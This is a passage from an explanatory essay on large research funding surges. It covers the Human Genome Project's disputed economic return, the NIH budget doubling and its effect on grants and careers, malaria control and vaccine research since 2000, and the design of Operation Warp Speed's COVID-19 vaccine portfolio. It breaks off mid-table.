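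Williams also points out that the study does not measure the overall effect of Celera's entry. Celera restricted 6 percent of the genes for at most two years. If its competition brought the whole sequence forward by even one year, the benefit probably outweighed the harm.

### The claim of $141 for every dollar

The American research organization Battelle (2011) produced the best-known estimate of the project's return. It calculated that $3.8 billion of federal spending ($5.6 billion in 2010 prices) had generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010, a return of 141 to 1. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing machines, paid for the study.

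About $758 billion of the total is the output of the whole American genomics industry since 1993, including some drug company research and the money that suppliers and employees spent. The project can't deserve credit for all of this, because the specialist genomics companies in Battelle's study already employed 15,254 people in 1993, when the project had read very little human DNA. By 2010 they employed 37,200. Many of those people would also have had other productive jobs without the industry.

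The project's own spending accounts for only $16.8 billion of the output. Battelle got this figure by multiplying the $5.6 billion spent by about three. The claim that each dollar of NIH grants generates $2.57 comes from the same kind of calculation. The economist Bruce Weinberg objected that this method counts the scientists' salaries as a benefit. "Those aren't the benefits, those are the costs of sequencing the genome," he told Drake in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* Battelle's Martin Grueber defended the method as the best way to get an overall picture.

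The ratio also compares spending up to 2003 with output up to 2010. Battelle's update for the advocacy group United for Medical Research (2013) put the output at $965 billion and federal spending, including later genomics research, at $14.5 billion. That gives about $66 per dollar, but President Obama was still quoting $140 in 2015, as Levitan noted in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* (2015). The larger problem is that the update still treats an industry's activity as the project's benefit. The economist Robert Topel said the real question was how much people's health had gained, according to Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution*.

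### What medicine got

The medical claims in the 1990 plan were fairly cautious: the project would help doctors "eventually treat" many genetic diseases. By June 2000 the promises had grown. President Clinton said the sequence would revolutionize the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases." Collins expected genetic tests for common diseases within ten years and the first new treatments about five years after that.

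Ten years later, scientists had found the genes behind many rare diseases, which helped families who had gone years without a diagnosis. They had also found about 1,100 places in the genome that affect common diseases, but most change a person's risk only slightly. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues combined 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease and tested them on about 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants did not improve on predictions from ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure and family history.

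Battelle's report listed four cancer drugs, including Herceptin and imatinib (sold as Gleevec), as examples of what genomics had achieved. But American regulators approved Herceptin in 1998, before either draft of the genome existed, and imatinib came out of the earlier retrovirus research.

Collins conceded in 2010 that the project had only modestly affected everyday medicine, but argued that people tend to overestimate a new technology's early effects and underestimate its later ones. The search for a sickle cell treatment supports his argument. In one of the 1990 letters, critics argued that more sequencing would not help, because scientists had known the faulty gene for over 20 years without finding a cure. In 2007 and 2008, researchers used the finished sequence and later maps of how people's DNA differs to survey the whole genome, and linked another gene, *BCL11A*, to a form of hemoglobin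 that can make up for the fault. Researchers then found a switch for that gene in DNA that the letter writers would have called junk. Britain and the United States approved a treatment that edits the switch in late 2023, more than 20 years after the first drafts of the genome. Its U.S. list price is $2.2 million per patient.

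## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998–2003

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The money was for medical research in general, so no single measurement could show whether it had worked. After inflation, the budget rose by about two-thirds, far less than spending on AIDS or energy research had risen in earlier surges. But the NIH was already the world's largest public funder of research, and economists have studied its grants in unusual detail.

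The agency's budget had grown much faster before, from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965, according to Sampat in *Taking Stock*. In 1963 Vannevar Bush told Congress that large enough sums of research money would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre."

### The rise and the freeze

*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that supporters in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Advocates placed poll-tested messages in newspapers and recruited leading scientists to argue for the increase.

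The table compares the budget with applications for R01 grants and their equivalents, the main grants that let scientists run their own laboratories. The 2007 application figures come from a slightly different count.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget ($ billion) | Applications for main grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14 | 20,500 | 31% |
| 1999 | 16 | 22,100 | 32% |
| 2000 | 18 | 22,200 | 32% |
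| 2001 | 20 | 22,000 | 32% |
| 2002 | 23 | 22,300 | 31% |
| 2003 | 27 | 24,700 | 30% |
| 2004 | 28 | 27,700 | 25% |
| 2005 | 29 | 28,500 | 23% |
| 2006 | 29 | 29,200 | 21% |
| 2007 | 29 | 27,200 | 24% |

Research prices kept rising while the NIH budget was frozen, so its purchasing power had fallen by 10.9 percent by 2007. The freeze was milder than the cuts to energy research, which lost most of its federal money after 1981, but the share of applications the NIH funded still fell by nearly a third in three years.

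### Bigger grants, more postdocs and new buildings

The NIH spent 88 percent more on research grants in 2003 than in 1998, but the number of grants rose by only 37 percent. The average grant grew from about $291,000 a year to $401,000, an increase of about 15 percent after adjusting for the rising price of research.

Laboratory heads used much of the money to hire postdocs, who are researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts. The number of postdocs in biology rose by 18 percent during the doubling. Much of the increase came from abroad, so the United States did not have to wait for its own universities to train more people. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s to do so.

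Universities also built new laboratories. The economist Paula Stephan describes in *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012) how some borrowed to pay for them, expecting overhead payments on future grants to cover the debt. Universities also hired researchers on "soft money", meaning the researchers had to win grants to pay their own salaries.

The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant was 42.9 in 2005, up from 37.3 in the mid-1980s. The rise began long before the doubling, which did not reverse it.

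### Why demand for grants outlasted the increase

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble after 2003 with a model that economists use for business investment. The number of researchers in year t is

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + I(t)

where δ is the share who leave each year and I is the number of recruits. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 500 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it grows to 12,000 in four equal steps, it needs 1,000 recruits in the first year and 1,075 in the fourth. After that it needs only 600 a year. Openings fall by 44 percent even though the field never shrinks, and by then students and postdocs have started training in the expectation of many more jobs.

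The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued in 2008 that this imbalance was built into the NIH system. Research grants pay for much of the training of young biologists, so the number of trainees follows the research budget instead of the number of permanent jobs. Several years later, those trainees need grants of their own. First-time applications rose by 23 percent between 2002 and 2004, just as the budget stopped growing.

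The NIH had also committed much of its budget in advance, because most grants run for several years. It went on supporting about 47,000 research grants a year after 2003, but the number of new and renewed main grants fell from 7,450 in 2003 to 6,061 in 2006.

Scientists responded to the worse odds by applying more often. In Freeman and Van Reenen's model, a scientist wants one grant worth V, each proposal costs c to write, and each succeeds with probability p. Writing a second proposal raises the chance of getting at least one grant by p(1 − p), so it is worthwhile if

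p(1 − p) × V > c

If a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, a scientist with a 95 percent chance of success should write only one. When that chance falls to 70 percent, the same scientist should write two. Leading scientists who had felt safe during the doubling therefore began to submit more proposals, which increased the competition. By 2007 winners of new grants had submitted 2.1 proposals or revisions per award, up from 1.7 in 2003, and only 28 percent had succeeded at the first attempt, down from 51 percent. Scientists spent more time writing and reviewing proposals and less on research.

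Universities with loans to repay and staff paid from grants could not cut back quickly, so a temporary period of fast growth left them needing large numbers of grants every year. Repeated failure to win grants should eventually reduce this demand by driving some scientists out and discouraging students from entering, but the demand has lasted a long time. According to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, the NIH now funds only about 10 percent of applications. The recent switch to paying for whole grants up front has probably contributed to that.

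### Did the doubling produce more science?

Publication counts don't clearly show that the doubling sped up discovery, though most biomedical scientists think it did. The biophysicist Frederick Sachs found that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999, without the jump he might have expected from so much new money. The life sciences' share of American scientific papers did not rise. Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, however, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling.

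Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied 14,547 scientists, comparing those who won their first R01 grant before the doubling, and those who won it late in the doubling, with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Relative to their comparison groups, the later winners published 14 percent fewer papers in the five years after the award than the earlier winners had, and those papers drew 16 percent fewer citations. The drop was largest among the most capable scientists, and Lerchenmueller concludes that easier money led them to choose safer projects. But much of the later winners' five years fell after 2003, when laboratories were struggling to renew their grants, so the budget freeze could explain some of the decline.

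Other evidence suggests diminishing returns without a fall in total output. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* estimates that a laboratory head publishes about 0.33 percent more papers for each 1 percent of extra funding. At that rate, doubling the funding would produce about 26 percent more papers, with slightly lower average quality.

### How much of the money goes into higher pay

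In a 1998 study of scientists' pay, Goolsbee compared incomes in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households, with changes in federal research spending over about 25 years. He concluded that standard estimates of the benefits of that spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because some of the money goes to higher pay rather than more research. If spending rises by 10 percent and pay by 3 percent, the money buys only about 7 percent more work, and an evaluator who assumed 10 percent would overstate the increase by more than 40 percent.

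The effect on pay was probably smaller during the NIH doubling than after Sputnik. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that nearly all American scientists were trained in the United States in the years after Sputnik, while by 2000 laboratories could recruit from all over the world. The budget rose 76 percent adjusted for consumer prices and 66 percent adjusted for research prices, so research became about 6 percent more expensive relative to other goods in five years, and some of that increase would have happened without the doubling.

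### The cost of changing subjects

A surge aimed at one problem also has to draw scientists away from the subjects they know. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used text analysis to score how closely each NIH call for research on a chosen topic resembled the earlier work of about 140,000 scientists who might have applied. Myers then estimated how much extra money it would take to attract them when the match was poorer.

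Getting scientists to change topics took a great deal of money. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2024), gives an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more expected funding would get scientists to accept a topic only about 1 percent less similar to their past work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Changing subjects may mean buying equipment that costs over $100,000, learning a new literature and giving up work that the scientist prefers.

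Targeted grants still led to at least as many papers as ordinary grants. Myers found this by comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants, using differences in luck between funding competitions to separate the effect of a grant from the ability of its winner. The sample included 4,949 targeted applications and 29,488 ordinary ones. Myers suggests that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the cost of switching. Winners of targeted grants also tended to stay with their new subjects.

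The targeted programs in the study were small compared with the NIH as a whole, so they could recruit the scientists who found it easiest to switch topics. A surge that needed thousands of scientists would have to recruit some whose work was much further from the topic, and each of them would probably cost more to attract.

### What another $10 million produces

The best evidence on the marginal return comes from a 2019 study of private companies' patents by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues. Because the NIH gives more money to subjects that already look promising, the study used funding differences that had little to do with promise. Review panels score each application, but funding depends partly on how it ranks against others that the same panel has reviewed. An application can therefore win in a weak group when an equally good one loses in a strong group, so some areas of research receive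 extra money.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.3 more private patents. About half of these patents were for diseases outside the main area of the institute that funded the research. Companies did not cut their patenting in other areas to produce them. Myers reports that each extra dollar of NIH money led to drug revenue with a present value of $0.40 to $1.70. Revenue excludes any value a drug has to patients beyond its price, and medical advances that no company sells.

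Sampat, who worked on the study, warns that patents and citations are incomplete measures of health. He also describes research showing that peer reviewers' scores predict later papers and patents across the whole range of funded applications, but a reanalysis found that they predict much less near the funding cutoff. When the NIH began rejecting more applications after 2003, it therefore probably turned away many that were about as good as those it funded.

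### Size and speed

These findings are compatible because the windfalls in the patent study were too small to change scientists' pay across the country. The study therefore measures the return when research prices stay roughly the same, whereas a surge would raise them. Applying Goolsbee's correction of 30 to 50 percent reduces the 2.3 patents to between 1.5 and 1.8, still well above zero. If the sponsor wanted all the research on one topic, the cost of switching subjects would reduce the figure further. No comparable estimate exists for a budget several times larger.

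The evidence therefore supports a larger medical research budget more strongly than it supports raising the budget so fast. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption grows more than in proportion to the speed of expansion, because building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If adding x researchers in a year costs a × x², then adding a total of X in equal steps over n years costs

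a × X² / n

Taking twice as long to add the same number of researchers halves this cost. If the field in the earlier example added its 2,000 researchers over ten years instead of four, the cost of disruption would fall by 60 percent, and recruitment would drop by 24 percent at the end instead of 44 percent.

This argument leaves out the value of getting results sooner, so it applies poorly to a war or an epidemic. Freeman and Van Reenen also note that a sudden jump in funding can be best if most of the cost is a fixed, one-time expense. Neither reason justified the doubling, because medical research in 1998 had no special deadline and depended heavily on people.

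A steady rise of 7 percent a year would have doubled the budget by 2008, but it would have given the NIH roughly $40 billion less over the decade. Congress, which sets budgets every year, might also have abandoned the plan halfway, so supporters of medical research had good reason to take the money while they could get it. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), Freeman and Van Reenen suggest reducing the damage from such booms by adding a small extra payment to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers when growth stops.

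## Malaria research and control since 2000

Malaria, a disease caused by a parasite that mosquitoes carry from person to person, still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children under five. Most of the money spent on fighting it after 2000 paid for mosquito nets, insecticides and drugs that already existed, unlike the doubling of the NIH budget, which paid for research.

An earlier surge against malaria began in 1955, when the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate the disease, mainly by spraying the walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the planners assumed they already knew enough and treated further research as unnecessary. International money went only to countries that followed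 the standard plan. The campaign made considerable progress in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*, but left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Some mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and some parasites to chloroquine, the drug found in the American wartime search. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped paying in 1963. After a severe epidemic in Sri Lanka, until then a model for other countries, WHO's members conceded in 1969 that many countries could only hope to control malaria for the time being. By then support for malaria research had collapsed, because the disease had seemed to be disappearing.

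### The new money

Between 1975 and 1994, foreign aid for malaria control was less than $20 million a year. Four organizations changed this. The Medicines for Malaria Venture, a nonprofit drug developer, opened in Geneva in 1999. The Gates Foundation, created in 2000, became a leading funder of research on vaccines, drugs and insecticides. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, set up in 2002, collects money mainly from governments and passes it to national health programs. In 2005 President George W. Bush announced the President's Malaria Initiative, which promised $1.2 billion over five years to halve malaria deaths in 15 African countries. The Global Fund now provides 57 percent of international money for malaria programs and had invested $21.4 billion in them by June 2026.

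Haakenstad, Harle and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking spending on malaria by source in 106 countries, 2000–16*, estimated that total spending, including what patients paid, rose from $1.2 billion in 2000 to $4.3 billion in 2016. Donors provided roughly $0.2 billion of the total in 2000 and $2.4 billion in 2016. WHO's annual malaria reports give lower totals because they leave out much of the spending on patient care. The table shows WHO's totals, unadjusted for inflation.

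| Year | Spending on malaria control ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 |

The fastest growth in malaria aid ended around 2010. *Examining malaria treatment and prevention spending efficiency in malaria-endemic countries, 2000–2020* (Apeagyei, Cogswell and colleagues, 2024) reports that this aid grew by 28.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2010 and by 3.5 percent a year from 2011 to 2019. Haakenstad's team found that it shrank by 1.9 percent a year between 2010 and 2018. By both estimates, the surge ended several years before progress against the disease stalled.

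Research funding also grew, from about $84 million in 1993 to $323 million in 2004, according to surveys by the Wellcome Trust and the Malaria R&D Alliance. It has changed much less since. Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025), part of an annual survey of research funders, reported $690 million in 2023, the second-lowest total in a decade and about a sixth of what the world spent on control.

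### What known tools achieved

In 2015 Samir Bhatt and colleagues published the best-known estimate of what malaria control had achieved, in *Nature*. They collected surveys that had tested people for the parasite at more than 27,000 places and times across Africa. They combined these with data on how many people slept under insecticide-treated nets, lived in sprayed houses or had access to artemisinin-based drugs, the standard modern treatment. A statistical model then related infection in each place to the local environment and to the use of these tools. Setting all three to zero in the model gave a counterfactual, so the benefit was

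cases averted = cases predicted without the tools − cases predicted with them

"The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa between 2000 and 2015" (Nature, 2015) estimates that the share of people infected halved over that period and the rate of illness fell by 40 percent. Bed nets, drugs and insecticide spraying prevented an estimated 663 million cases, with a plausible range of 542 million to 753 million. Nets accounted for 68 percent of these, drugs for 22 percent and spraying for 10 percent.

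*Malaria*, a review of progress up to 2015, compares this estimate with the 943 million cases that Africa avoided because rates fell below their 2000 level. By that comparison, the tools prevented about 70 percent of those cases. Better housing and the growth of cities probably explain some of the rest.

*Global Fight against Malaria* points out that the split between the tools doesn't show which one works best, because nets reached far more people than spraying did. The model's estimate for nets could also include improvements that had other causes but happened at the same time. But trials had already shown that nets cut malaria cases by about half and child deaths by about a fifth. In *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, Eisele and Steketee (2011) concluded from household surveys that national programs were getting the results expected from the trials.

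All three tools were older than the surge. Researchers had tested treated nets in large trials from the late 1980s, according to *The fabric of life*. Chinese scientists had isolated artemisinin in 1972, and DDT dated from the 1940s. Later research made the tools easier to use, for instance by producing nets that hold their insecticide for years, but most of the gains before 2015 came from giving people tools that already worked. Families too poor to buy nets would mostly have gone without them, so the surge probably deserves credit for a large part of the 663 million. Because that return came mostly from delivery, it is weak evidence of what a surge in malaria research can do.

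### Vaccines, drugs and better nets

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, took 37 years to develop. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, an American military laboratory, and the company that is now GSK began working on it in 1984. In 1997 researchers reported that it had protected six of seven volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them. HIV vaccine developers have never had such a quick test because infecting volunteers with HIV would be unethical. But the malaria test measured protection in adults over a few weeks, which was a poor predictor of how well the vaccine would protect African children over several years.

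The Gates Foundation began paying for trials of GSK's RTS,S malaria vaccine in children in 2001, when GSK had little commercial reason to continue alone. The final trial followed 15,459 infants and young children in seven African countries from 2009 to 2014. Among those who started at 5 to 17 months and received four doses, the vaccine reduced malaria cases by 36 percent over four years. WHO then wanted pilot programs, partly because vaccinated children in the trial had suffered more meningitis, but the pilots didn't start until 2019. WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021. The pilots later showed a 13 percent fall in deaths from all causes except injury among children whose age made them eligible for the vaccine, and no sign that the vaccine caused meningitis.

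Oxford University's R21 vaccine uses the same parasite protein as RTS,S but costs $2 to $4 a dose, less than half the early price of RTS,S. In a trial of 4,800 children, R21 prevented 68 to 75 percent of cases over the first year, and WHO recommended it in 2023. Protection from both vaccines fades, so a one-year result for R21 can't be compared with a four-year result for RTS,S.

WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that 24 countries were using a malaria vaccine by October 2025. The vaccines had no part in the gains before 2015. The funding surge probably sped up the development of RTS,S, which might otherwise never have had a final trial. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) attributes part of a wider decline in vaccine research funding to the success of the malaria trials.

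New bed nets have had a faster effect. Most older nets used only pyrethroids, a class of insecticide that many mosquitoes now survive. Newer ones add a second insecticide or a chemical that weakens the mosquito's resistance. In a Tanzanian trial reported in 2022, one type reduced cases in children by 44 percent over two years compared with standard nets. The newer types made up 10 percent of nets shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84 percent in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025*.

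Drug research has also produced GanLum, a possible successor to current treatments. According to GHTC's *A year in review*, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and Novartis reported in November 2025 that the drug had done well in its final trial, including against resistant parasites.

Gene drives are much further from use. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London used one that makes female mosquitoes infertile, and it wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Target Malaria, a research group that the Gates Foundation supports, hopes to use the method in Africa. In August 2025, after opposition from campaigners, Burkina Faso ordered the group to stop its work in the country. Releasing such mosquitoes could also affect neighboring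 countries, so whether anyone uses them will depend on more than research funding.

### Why progress stalled

The death rate halved between 2000 and 2015 but has barely fallen since, and the case rate has risen slightly.

| Worldwide rate | 2000 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk | 79.4 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk | 28.6 | 14.9 | 13.8 |

Malaria cases rose from 230 million in 2015 to 282 million in 2024, and deaths rose from 578,000 to 610,000. Population growth explains most of this. It also raised the worldwide case rate, because a growing share of the people at risk live in Africa, where malaria is most common. Within WHO's African region, which has 94 percent of cases, the rate fell by 2 percent. Control programs have therefore roughly maintained their earlier gains as the population they protect has grown, but they have stopped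 making further progress.

Funding is part of the answer. After adjusting for American inflation, spending rose by less than a fifth between 2014 and 2024, while the population of sub-Saharan Africa grew by more than a quarter. Even steady funding per person would not have been enough for steady progress, because nets wear out:

people protected ≈ nets delivered per year × years each net lasts × people per net

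Manufacturers shipped 168 million nets to the region in 2024. Planners usually assume that a net lasts three years and protects 1.8 people, so annual shipments of this size would protect about 900 million people, or four-fifths of those at risk. But Amelia Bertozzi-Villa and colleagues estimated in 2021 that households keep a net for only about 1.6 years, which reduces the number protected to about 500 million, or 44 percent. That is close to the 47 percent who slept under a treated net in 2024, a share that has hardly changed since 2015. A constant supply of nets keeps malaria at a lower level but doesn't continue to reduce it. The malariologist Mark Boyd had warned in 1939 that control should be a policy rather than a campaign.

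Insecticide resistance has made standard nets less effective. Between 2020 and 2024, 48 of the 53 countries that reported on pyrethroid resistance confirmed it. The Tanzanian trial suggests the loss can be large, but resistance can't be the whole explanation, since case rates haven't fallen even as newer nets have replaced the old ones. Drug resistance mainly threatens future progress. Parasites partly resistant to artemisinin have spread in at least four African countries, but the standard drug combinations still cure most infections.

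Weak health systems also make the tools less effective. In recent surveys of 21 African countries, fewer than half of children taken to a health provider with a fever received a diagnosis. In five countries, more than 60 percent of children with a fever go to private providers, where testing is often poor. Conflict makes this worse. Ethiopia, where fighting has disrupted health services, had 2.9 million more cases in 2024 than in 2023.

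A simpler explanation than these is that the money had reached diminishing returns. WHO's figures allow a rough test. Malaria control prevented about 1 million deaths in 2024 at a cost of $3.9 billion, an average of $3,900 per death. In a briefing on its report, WHO also cites a modelled estimate that the President's Malaria Initiative prevents 107,000 deaths a year. Its budget was just under $800 million, or about $7,400 per death. If cutting a fifth of the money would lead to roughly 107,000 more deaths a year, the marginal return is about half the average.

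The comparison is crude because both estimates come from models, and the first probably includes some benefits of better housing and economic growth, not just of control programs. Still, $7,400 is a very low price for saving a life. Returns seem to have diminished since the first nets reached unprotected villages, but over half the people at risk still don't sleep under a net, so the programs could still put much more money to good use.

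### After the aid cuts of 2025

Official development aid fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, largely because of American cuts. WHO reports that countries and donors kept most net campaigns and preventive drug programs running, but canceled or postponed most planned surveys. Global Fund programs still distributed 196 million nets in 2025. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, Sands (2025) nevertheless expected the 2025 figures to show more cases and deaths. He runs the Global Fund, which was seeking money at the time.

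The first national figures are mixed. Reported cases in Burkina Faso fell by 32 percent from 2024 to 2025, and deaths by 44 percent (allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). Malawi reported 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, and officials credited nets handed out in 2024 and 2025 (allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases*, 2026). But across southern Africa, cases have risen over the past two years (allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, 2026). Malaria varies from year to year with rainfall, and clinics that lack tests or staff report fewer cases. Nets bought before the cuts are also still protecting people, so much of the damage from the cuts may not appear until those nets wear out.

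Malaria No More UK's *The price of retreat* projected 82,000 extra deaths by 2030 if the Global Fund raised about 20 percent less than in its previous round, and 990,000 if prevention collapsed. The charity campaigns for malaria funding, but past resurgences make it plausible that cuts would increase deaths. At a summit in November 2025, donors promised the fund about $11.3 billion, with some pledges still to come. Its target was $18 billion, and it had raised $15.7 billion in the previous round.

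### The argument over eradication

WHO never formally gave up the goal of eradicating malaria, but few people took it seriously until October 2007, when Bill and Melinda Gates called for it at a meeting in Seattle. In 2019 a commission organized by the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050 with about $2 billion more a year. Supporters can point out that WHO has certified 47 countries as free of malaria, and that eradication would end the expense of control, which otherwise has to continue forever.

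At a discount rate of 5 percent, eradication would save less money than it costs. An extra $2 billion a year for 25 years costs about $28 billion in present value, while ending $4 billion of annual spending in 2050 is worth about $24 billion today, even if success is certain. The case for eradication therefore depends on the lives it would save and on whether it would work.

WHO's own advisory group doubted that the commission's date could be met. It estimated that even if countries greatly expanded the use of existing tools, Africa would still have 11 million cases in 2050, and it declined to set a date of its own. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) reports that the group advised concentrating on getting control back on track. The last cases are also expensive to find. Apeagyei's team found that in 2020 governments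 spent a median of $404 per case in countries with little malaria, compared with $4 in those with the most. People who grow up with frequent infections develop partial immunity, which they lose if a campaign succeeds for some years and then runs out of money, a danger critics raised in 1955. The commission's date seems out of reach without tools much better than those now in use.

### Dependence on one foundation

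In 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria program, complained in an internal memo that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientific views. *The New York Times* reported on the memo in 2008. Kochi argued that so many leading scientists depended on the foundation that it was hard to find independent reviewers for their work. His main example was the foundation's support for giving preventive drugs to infants, for which he thought the evidence was weak. WHO recommended the practice in 2010, after further review.

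Kochi's wider concern is harder to dismiss, because the foundation has paid for products, for the trials that test them, and for studies of how well malaria spending works. For example, it funded Haakenstad's spending estimates, though according to the paper the foundation had no role in the analysis. The campaign of 1955 shows the risk of tying access to money to a single plan, because officials then had little reason to listen to scientists who doubted the plan.

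The foundation's dominance comes partly from the falling number of other large funders. In 2024 it provided 24 percent of malaria research money, compared with 27 percent from the NIH and 25 percent from industry, according to *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally* (Wanyoike, 2025). But the number of funders giving at least $10 million a year fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023, partly because American and British public agencies cut their spending. Scientists who disagree with the foundation have fewer places to apply, and many of them would have no malaria grants without its money.

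## COVID-19 vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

The first malaria vaccine took 37 years to develop, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. China released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and on December 8 Britain gave the first dose outside a clinical trial. The previous record for a new vaccine was four years, for mumps in the 1960s, according to Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*

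Several governments paid to speed up work on COVID-19 vaccines. The best-known program was Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020. Its goal was to supply 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021.

### Six vaccines on three platforms

The program's designers modeled it on the Manhattan Project. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna directed operations. They could make most decisions without waiting for other officials. The budget was $18 billion according to official accounts, but D'Souza and colleagues report that some insiders put it at $26 billion to $30 billion.

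Most vaccine projects fail, so the program backed six candidates on three platforms, or general methods of getting the immune system to recognize the virus. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA) give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a protein from the virus. Viral-vector vaccines use a different, harmless virus to carry instructions for making the same protein. Protein vaccines contain the protein itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

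| Platform | Developer | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorized December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Authorized December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Janssen | Authorized February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | Never authorized |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorized July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | Never authorized |

The program saved time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Regulators let companies combine early trial stages and run animal studies alongside human trials, and they reviewed data as it arrived. Officials prepared sites for the final trials while companies were still applying to begin the first ones.

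The final trials were also very large, which made them quick. Such a trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine works:

cases = volunteers × monthly infection rate × months

Doubling the number of volunteers in a vaccine trial halves the wait for enough infections to judge the vaccine. Pfizer's final trial began in July 2020 with a planned 30,000 volunteers, later raised to about 44,000. By mid-November, researchers had counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95 percent. HIV vaccine trials had taken years because far fewer of their volunteers became infected.

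The program invested in factories while the vaccines were still in trials and might still fail. It also signed advance purchase contracts, in which the government promised to buy a set number of doses of any vaccine that regulators authorized. In past epidemics the disease had sometimes disappeared before a vaccine was ready, leaving companies with nothing to sell, as the economist Alex Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do*.

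### The science before 2020

Tabarrok, who supported the program from the beginning, points out that it made no scientific discoveries. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 that altering one of the building blocks of mRNA stops it from provoking harmful inflammation. Other researchers had learned to protect fragile molecules like mRNA inside tiny droplets of fat. Karikó struggled to win grants and later joined BioNTech, the privately financed German company that designed Pfizer's vaccine.

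The vaccines also depended on research into other coronaviruses. These viruses enter cells using a protein called spike, which changes shape in the process. The most useful antibodies recognize its original shape. In 2017 scientists studying MERS, a related disease, reported that two small changes to the protein would hold it in that shape. This finding let Moderna and the NIH settle on a vaccine design within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence.

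*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) notes that the research system at the start of the pandemic was very different from the one Vannevar Bush had to work with. By 2020 the government had been funding research at universities and firms for 80 years, and the drug industry knew how to run large trials.

### The twentieth vaccine

*Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) uses information from August 2020 to estimate how likely each leading vaccine candidate was to succeed. D'Souza and colleagues use these estimates to show how a sponsor should choose four vaccines.

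The four most promising candidates each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed was 63.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent if they had failed independently, because three of them used killed virus and would all fail if that method did not work against COVID-19. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine would have raised the chance of at least one success to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance by itself.

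A simpler case shows why the swap helps. Suppose a platform works with probability q = 0.5, and each vaccine on a working platform succeeds with probability s = 0.6. Any one vaccine then has a 30 percent chance. With two vaccines, the chance of at least one success is:

- on the same platform, q × [1 − (1 − s)²] = 42 percent
- on different platforms, 1 − (1 − qs)² = 51 percent

A vaccine candidate on a new platform with only a 17 percent chance of success would be as useful as a second candidate on the old platform.

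The table shows what happens as a sponsor keeps adding whichever remaining candidate helps most.

| Candidate added | Platform | Its own chance of success | Added chance of at least one success (points) | Total chance |
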